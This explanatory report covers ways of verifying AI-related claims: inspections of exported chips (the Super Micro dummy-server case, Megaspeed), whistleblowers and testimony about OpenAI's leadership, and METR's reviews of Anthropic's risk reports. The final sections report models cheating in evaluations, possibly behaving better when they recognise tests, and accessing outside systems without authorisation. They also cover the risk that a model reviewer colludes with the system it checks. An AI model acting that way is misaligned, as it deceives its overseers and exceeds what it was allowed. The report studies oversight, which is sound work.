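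If BIS limited how much computing power foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers, auditors could add up each customer's use from billing records and allocation logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as medium. It has the same gaps as other uses of cloud providers' records.

### Why an inspector needs a list

Suppose an inspector finds 800 servers in a warehouse and confirms that all are genuine. If the manufacturer delivered 1,000, the other 200 may be in China, but the inspector cannot know that any are missing without a record of the delivery. The inspector has to start with a list of delivered servers and look for each one, as in a financial auditor's test of completeness.

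The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only a partial record of where exported chips are and who owns them. Licence applications and export filings give buyers and quantities, but these record past shipments, not what a site holds today, since the owner may have moved or legally sold some chips. US rules generally don't require owners to keep inventory logs, except at data centres with a special advance authorisation from BIS, which must keep logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this duty to other owners. They also propose a central registry of chips and their owners, though it would need cooperation from foreign resellers and governments, and smugglers would try to keep their resales out of it.

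Even a rough figure can expose a large fraud. If a company has bought tens of thousands of chips and its only known building has room for a few hundred, an inspector has good reason to investigate, even without knowing any serial numbers.

Visits to known sites can also miss secret activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of particular nuclear facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

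### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The account below is what prosecutors allege.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. False documents presented the company as the final user, while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

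As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped manage what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. Someone who checked only the paperwork would have found orders, a customer and a building that seemed to match.

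Deceiving the on-site inspectors took more effort. The men and their associates allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers at places where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and the group allegedly reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

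Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer.

An inspector who counted the boxes containing these dummies and compared the stickers with the delivery record could have found a perfect match. Opening a few boxes at random and switching on the servers would probably have revealed the fraud. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works, checking labels for signs of tampering, and checking the identity of everyone present against names submitted in advance. An even stronger test is to have a running chip identify itself with its internal key, which nobody can copy onto a sticker.

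The "high" rating for on-site inspection therefore seems justified only if the inspector tests the equipment. It is unclear from the Justice Department's announcement whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer, so the case does not show that the inspection failed. It does suggest that a visit makes smuggling more expensive, since the group had to obtain thousands of replicas, but that expense may have been small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers involved.

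Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies, and the department published images from the footage. The footage showed the deception itself, but to see it, an inspector would have needed to know about the cameras and have the right to view the recordings.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among the three that prosecutors announced in March. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). On 8 December, he was awaiting trial and Chang was still at large (The Korea Times, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and argues that they deceived it too.

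### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Some of the inspections of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, never took place. Megaspeed has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. US authorities said Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

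Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 why Nvidia had decided not to sell to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him saying that Nvidia had looked into its shipments to Megaspeed and that Megaspeed had blocked some of these checks. Computers containing Nvidia's chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Huang said Nvidia came to believe that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to.

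The refusals Huang described were therefore Megaspeed's refusals of checks by its supplier, not by the government. Like a refused audit, they are a reason for suspicion but not proof. The investigators requested records before Nvidia ended its sales, so the refusals may not have been Nvidia's only reason for ending them.

Huang admitted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed a long and complicated supply chain. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips or broken export controls. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating.

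A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). This did not clear Megaspeed, which was already under criminal investigation. On 23 November, the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying advanced US chips without a licence. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It did not need to prove that any of them had smuggled chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

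Prosecutors made a more specific allegation on 8 December, five days after the hearing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), they added a Chinese businessman, Sam Shao, to the case against Liaw and Chang and alleged that the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers, among others. The department describes Shao as a fugitive and alleges that he financed the purchases and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for.

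Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the case appears to be the first official link between Megaspeed and smuggling charges. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and neither Oreskovic nor The Korea Times identifies it as Company-1.

The questioning produced an account of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, including refusals that an inventory could not have shown. It did not establish what was in the unopened boxes or whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. It also did not settle how much Nvidia knew, and Teter had contradicted Huang in separate testimony the day before. Documents may help resolve this, and Hendrix reports that Scott announced he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records related to the matter.

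Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed also had a limited effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia chips. Nvidia may still have stopped its own sales, because a server maker or reseller could have supplied the chips. A supplier's ban on a customer covers only its own sales, so finding later deliveries requires trade records or a chip registry.

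The investigation may have faced obstacles inside the government as well. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through a senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. The department has not said who gave the instruction. The restriction may have an innocent explanation, such as a wish to coordinate with the Justice Department. But legal powers to demand records are much less useful if a company can influence how investigators approach it.

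### Combining visits with location checks

Visits and location checks are most useful together when one can settle what the other leaves uncertain. Suppose a company receives 10,000 chips, and 9,000 later reply to a landmark quickly enough to rule out their being in China. The company claims that the other 1,000 are in storage. An inspector can go to the warehouse, choose some of the stored chips at random, and have them switched on and connected to equipment that checks their keys. Because of the location check, the inspector has to sample from only 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. The visit covers boxed chips, which cannot reply to a landmark.

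The location check would not have been enough for Megaspeed's unopened boxes. For weeks or months after delivery, neither a chip in storage nor a chip on its way to China would have sent a signal, so someone still had to open the boxes to see whether the chips were inside.

Combining the methods adds less if both rely on the same incomplete list of chips. It also does little about remote users in China, since the chips they use are where they should be. Nvidia's version would use its own servers as landmarks, which is a concern because Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking. BIS could reduce this problem by running some landmarks itself or having independent auditors test Nvidia's.

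BIS cannot visit every site. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully make up the shortfall. They propose continuous location checks, video inspections periodically or when something looks wrong, and on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports and unexplained results.

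They also want private auditors, accredited by BIS, to do some of the work, but no such accreditation exists yet. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is a warning against letting exporters or their customers choose who inspects them. BIS could assign the auditors and spot-check their work, much as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. It would then need fewer inspectors of its own than if it visited every site, but it would still need some.

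The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Congress was still considering it in December. Landmark servers for these checks would be cheap, but following up on chips that fail to reply would cost more, because officials or auditors would have to find out whether each group of chips was broken, in storage or missing.

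## Interviews, whistleblowers and sworn testimony

An inspector can establish that 200 servers are missing from a warehouse, but may have to ask the people who worked there where the servers went. People are often the only source for similar facts about AI development. Suppose a company's evaluation log shows that engineers scheduled a test for dangerous cyber capabilities and never ran it. The log can look the same whether the software broke or a manager cancelled the test for fear of the result. Someone who was involved can say which happened, and may still have a message that supports their account.

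Witnesses can reveal what an executive knew when approving a release, and whether staff followed a written safety procedure or only filled in the form afterwards. They may also know of a training run that appears in no record. Unexplained chip-hours might lead an auditor to suspect such a run, but an engineer who worked on it can say what it was for and where it ran.

### Incentives and penalties for lying

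How much a statement is worth depends partly on why the speaker is making it and on what happens if it is false:

| Kind of statement | The speaker's incentives | Penalty for lying (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary interview | Usually wants to keep a job or a good relationship with the company; can decline to answer | Often none when the interviewer is a private auditor; lying to a federal official can be a crime even without an oath |
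| Protected disclosure | Has chosen to come forward, perhaps from conscience, a grievance or hope of a reward; may fear retaliation | Usually loss of legal protection, which requires a reasonable belief that the report is true |
| Testimony under oath | May have had no choice about appearing; wants to avoid both perjury and self-incrimination | Up to five years in prison for perjury under federal law |

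An oath makes lying riskier, but prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false. A witness who claims not to remember takes a much smaller risk. Sworn questioning also works only if the questioner knows what to ask, whereas a whistleblower can report something nobody outside the company knew about.

In 2022, Microsoft ran GPT-4's first tests outside OpenAI, using the unreleased model in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. According to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*, Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee reported it. The admission makes the employee's account much more credible, because Microsoft had no obvious reason to confirm a test that never happened.

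### The three personnel-based layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. All three take advantage of how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

The proposed whistleblower program would let employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer had made to the verifier, so that they could recognise false ones. Employees would also meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence them. The program could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

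Interviews target employees who do not intend to reveal anything. If several people have to lie about the same project, their stories may conflict. To protect trade secrets, the verifier would ask only about a narrow list of agreed topics. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse.

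Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other countries may find such evidence hard to check.

Baker and colleagues consider these three layers the most ready for use because they are familiar, fairly cheap and need no new hardware, but they call the layers' effectiveness unclear. Scher and Thiergart also cite the strong precedent, and they expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for claims about models, development practices and chip production. No experiment settles the disagreement. A regulator could open a reporting channel quickly, but doing so would not show how many violations it would catch.

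Whether insiders reveal a violation depends largely on how many people take part in it and how loyal they are. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. These companies define a contributor differently, and their lists probably leave out other people who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. If the company confines the secret to ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. If it also picks people who are only a tenth as likely to report, the chance is about 1%. Real people do not decide independently, since one threat can silence a whole team and one report can encourage others. But the example shows why a whistleblower program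 that works for an ordinary training run might miss a violation known only to a small, carefully chosen group.

People can also protect the technical layers by reporting attempts to defeat them. To defeat the security features of AI chips, a state would need someone to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with the hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design would normally require several approvals and become known to many people at the manufacturer.

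Automation could weaken interviews, whistleblowing and sworn testimony by reducing the number of people a project needs. Humans would probably still run the organisation and maintain the buildings, but fewer of them would see the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could require AI systems doing engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The company could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know and could report it.

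### What OpenAI's directors were told

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was dismissed by the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. He returned five days later, after employees protested. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, explained part of the decision in a 2024 podcast, Metacast's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that Altman had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, and that this made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

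Toner was not under oath. OpenAI's published account came from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, of which the company released only a summary. The review found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that the lawyers thought the directors were free to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

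The summary does not directly contradict Toner, because a director can distrust what the chief executive says about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether the lawyers examined her allegation or, if they did, which documents they compared it with.

Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. He sued the company, Altman and others for allegedly betraying its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In a recorded deposition, Tasha McCauley, another former director, described lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This supports Toner's account of the board's distrust, but it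 does not identify a particular false statement about safety.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman incorrectly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She said she then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

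The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which also came up in the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section was about what Altman had told Murati about the safety board. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025 shows that every screenshot in that section came from Murati, and that Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew, but testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

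On this point, Sutskever's memo adds almost nothing beyond Murati's screenshots, so a director who read it and then spoke to her heard two accounts from the same source. The director might have thought that two senior executives had independently reached the same conclusion. Murati had spoken to Altman and Kwon herself, so her testimony is direct evidence of what they told her.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, also testified at the trial. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was responding to an assumption, his opinion about a director's duties was not evidence that the review was missing. Musk's side had paid him an estimated $300,000 to $375,000 by the time he testified,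 at $1,500 an hour.

When Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman replied that he was unaware of what they had said but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) says Musk quit after the other founders refused to give him control or merge the organisation into his car company, Tesla. That may explain why Musk sued, but it has little bearing on what Altman said to Murati.

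The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. She had warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), so the verdict does not establish who was right about the safety board.

The allegations have quite different levels of support:

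| Allegation | Evidence made public | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it | A former employee's report, and Microsoft's reversal of its denial | Largely settled |
| The board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him | Former directors' sworn testimony, WilmerHale's finding and Altman's own description | Largely settled, though not whether the distrust was justified |
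| Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model from review | Murati's sworn account, and screenshots she supplied | The complete messages, and Kwon's account of the legal advice |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped a review it needed | An assertion by Musk's lawyers; Sutskever did not know | The safety board's records and the rules in force at the time |
| Altman misinformed directors about safety processes | Toner's public statement; McCauley's sworn but more general testimony | Board papers, compared with records of the actual processes |

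### Exit agreements and legal protection

Former employees could not always speak freely. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be most of their wealth. Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

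A few days later, Vox published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. The documents showed that the threat to people's equity was real, which would have been hard to prove from the memories of people who had promised to keep quiet. But like an approval in a log, the signature did not show that Altman had read the page, so the evidence about whether he knew of the provision was still largely his own word.

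In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against covered employees who report certain matters to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also prohibits developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

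The law would protect an OpenAI evaluator who reported a reasonable belief that the company had broken it by skipping a promised test of GPT-6 Astra. If the company then dismissed the evaluator and a court found that the report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

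The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update whoever made a report every month, and share reports at least every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. OpenAI's directors might have benefited from such a channel in 2023, because they depended on the chief executive for information about safety.

SB 53's main weakness is its definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition would probably exclude a technician who noticed an undeclared cluster of chips, or a contractor who ran the company's tests. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected illegality, but it is less useful when a danger doesn't involve breaking a rule. SB 53 also doesn't protect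 somebody who goes to a newspaper.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would also cover contractors, and it would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety or national security even when no law had been broken. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to court. They could not sign these rights away, even in an exit agreement like OpenAI's.

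### Memory, motives and lawyers

Legal protection may bring more people forward, but it does not make their accounts accurate. When Sutskever testified almost two years after Altman's dismissal, he was not certain which director had asked him to write his memo or exactly what the request was. The memo repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive.

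Nearly every witness in the case had a possible motive to slant their testimony. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Murati became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman, and now runs another AI company. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about an article by Toner that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Such motives are a reason to look for other evidence, but they do not make a statement false, and people with no stake in a company rarely know what happened inside it.

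Adding more witnesses is of limited help. The German broadcaster DW reports that Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who considered Altman untrustworthy. Even if all seven were sincere, their general opinion could not establish what Altman told Murati about one model. Colleagues also influence each other, as Murati influenced Sutskever.

Lawyers can limit what testimony reveals. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to state what he had thought his OpenAI shares were worth when Altman was fired, a figure that might have helped show whether money affected his later support for Altman's return. "I have to obey my attorney," he said. His side also limited the deposition to seven hours. A comment published with the transcript notes that he did not know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI. An investigator would want to know who pays for a witness's legal advice, though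 his answer does not show that anyone coached him.

Fear of retaliation also affects how people handle records. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the directors' discussions "disappear". He sent it to the independent directors in a form designed to vanish, because he worried about leaks. Lawyers had a copy, so the court could examine it. If nobody had kept one, evidence of the directors' reasons for acting would have depended much more on their memories.

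News reports can also misstate what a witness said. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), she said this about Musk. One of the reports is presumably wrong, and the recording would show which.

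### Checking testimony against records

An investigator looking into GPT-4 Turbo could first secure the messages, the legal advice and the safety board's files, so that nobody could alter them in response to the questions. The investigator could then interview Altman, Murati and Kwon separately, before showing them any documents. Witnesses who have just read a message may mistake its contents for their own memories, or make up a story that fits it.

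The records would then narrow the dispute. If the safety board had a complete list of its reviews and GPT-4 Turbo was not on it, the model did not go through the board. The written policy might show whether it was required to. A dated email from Kwon could show what advice Altman had received before he spoke to Murati. These records would not prove that Altman had read the email carefully or meant to mislead her. But if Altman, Kwon and Murati all agreed that Altman and Kwon had discussed it that morning, a misunderstanding would be harder to believe.

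Witnesses can in turn correct the records. Kwon might explain that he changed his advice in a phone call, which the emails would not show. An assistant might remember that the safety board sometimes approved models in a chat group without ever adding them to its list. The investigator would then know to request the phone records and the chat history.

The same method could help find undeclared compute. Suppose a former technician reports that a company is training a model in an undeclared building. The technician may be mistaken or may resent being dismissed, so the report alone should not lead to a fine, but it does give the regulator an address to check. The electricity supplier can say how much power the building used, and customs or sales records may show whether any AI chips went there. Power use no higher than an ordinary warehouse's would be good evidence against a large training run.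 If the building used 20 megawatts, the regulator has a reason to send an inspector.

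## Internal review bodies and the independence of auditors

A standing review body, such as a safety committee or a board of directors, routinely examines decisions, often before anything has gone wrong, whereas interviews and inspections often begin with a suspicion. The body's members may read the same logs as an auditor, but their main job is to judge the conclusions people drew from them.

### What a review body can judge

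A log can be complete and accurate while the safety argument built on it is wrong. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, and its developer concludes that it can't do the task. A reviewer might point out that a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 attempts in about 60% of such tests, yet would succeed about 100 times if users tried the task 10,000 times. The reviewer might also ask whether the testers gave the model the tools that users have.

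An approval can also remain on file after the system's use has changed. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them. The software may be the same, but people now rely on it for a different decision. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the decision the board approved it for and carries the same risk. Model updates, changes of provider and connections to new tools could all be reasons to reopen an approval. Erpenbach offers no data on how often approvals become outdated. A board that reopened every approval after every update would have little time for other work, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

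It is harder to tell whether anyone on a review committee could have said no. If the minutes list 40 approvals and no refusals, all 40 proposals may have been good, or staff may have withdrawn the weak ones before the meeting. The company may also have already announced the release dates, so nobody felt able to object. A reviewer would want to know when the members received the evidence, whether they had ever delayed anything, and what happened to people who disagreed.

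In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee can use this power only if it hears about a release in time. Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4 in India went ahead before OpenAI's safety board had approved them.

### Committees, certificates and outside reviews

Board committees, certification and outside reviews of a company's risk assessment answer different questions:

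| | Board committee | Management-system certification | Outside review of a risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Should the company go ahead? | Does the company follow a suitable process? | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? |
| Typical evidence | Briefings and internal documents | Policies, samples of records, interviews | The report, other non-public evidence, written answers |
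| Power to stop a release | Yes, if its mandate includes this | No | No |
| What the public sees | Usually little | The certificate and its scope | A published review, perhaps with redactions |

A board committee has the most authority, which is presumably why the White House accord wants auditors' findings to go to one. But managers usually decide what the committee reads, as OpenAI's former directors complained. Asking outsiders to check is one way around this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but it had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document.

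Companies can also ask their own specialists to criticise a safety argument. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does this for some of the company's risk reports. Such a team knows the systems far better than most directors, but its members work for the company whose argument they are criticising. Anthropic has shown drafts of the team's reviews to METR, which makes it harder for managers to hide an unwelcome finding.

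Certification is more standardised. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An outside certification body first examines the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. It normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

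A certificate is useful evidence that a process exists and that people follow it in the cases the certifier sampled. However, the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be, and a company can follow a good procedure and still reach a bad conclusion. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. METR has since found significant faults in the reasoning of Anthropic's risk reports, but the certificate could still be accurate.

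Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, describes a service that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with a certificate based on quarterly tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing addresses changes in the system better than an annual visit does, but it still depends on choosing the right tests.

### What METR disputed

A risk report is a company's written case that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. This lets a reviewer dispute one claim without rejecting the rest. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

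The clearest dispute was about a staff survey. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

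METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the most reassuring answer available in a survey of 16 employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. The survey's introduction also stated that Anthropic would use the answers to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

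At first, however, three of the 16 thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warned that the follow-up might have pressured them, but accepted that all five had changed their answers. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing, and METR expected Anthropic to revise its report.

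Anyone with the raw responses could have found the miscount. But the objection to the 50% option would stand even if every response were genuine and counted correctly.

METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied heavily on evidence outside the risk report. This included its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence.

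The March review, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work, had a similar outcome. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. In its own tests, METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two in the same way. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

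By November the disagreement was closer to the risk report's conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access to the private version of the report let METR check one of Anthropic's public claims. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than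 two". The public statement may have been literally true, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had.

### What METR took on trust

For its first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a plan to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee when it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next.

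Asking for details sometimes helped. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, pressure that could teach a model to leave its real motives out of what it writes. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The request could work without anyone suspecting a lie, because Anthropic itself had not looked closely enough.

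A later request exposed a more serious gap. By July 2026, a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found only three of the four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained the fourth case, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

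METR wrote in its March review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That statement was still correct, because the January incident happened in a test. But the incident was relevant, and apparently neither the company nor METR knew about it at the time.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe. Because Claude was judging Claude's conduct, a recommendation METR had made in March seems relevant. METR advised using several different AI models for important reviews, since one model might miss a problem or collude with the system it was checking.

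### Who controls the published review

METR's access and its freedom to publish changed from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the company's internal report. The November work was much deeper:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
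|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to the list of assumptions and to further questions, one employee interview | Review before publication; no changes |
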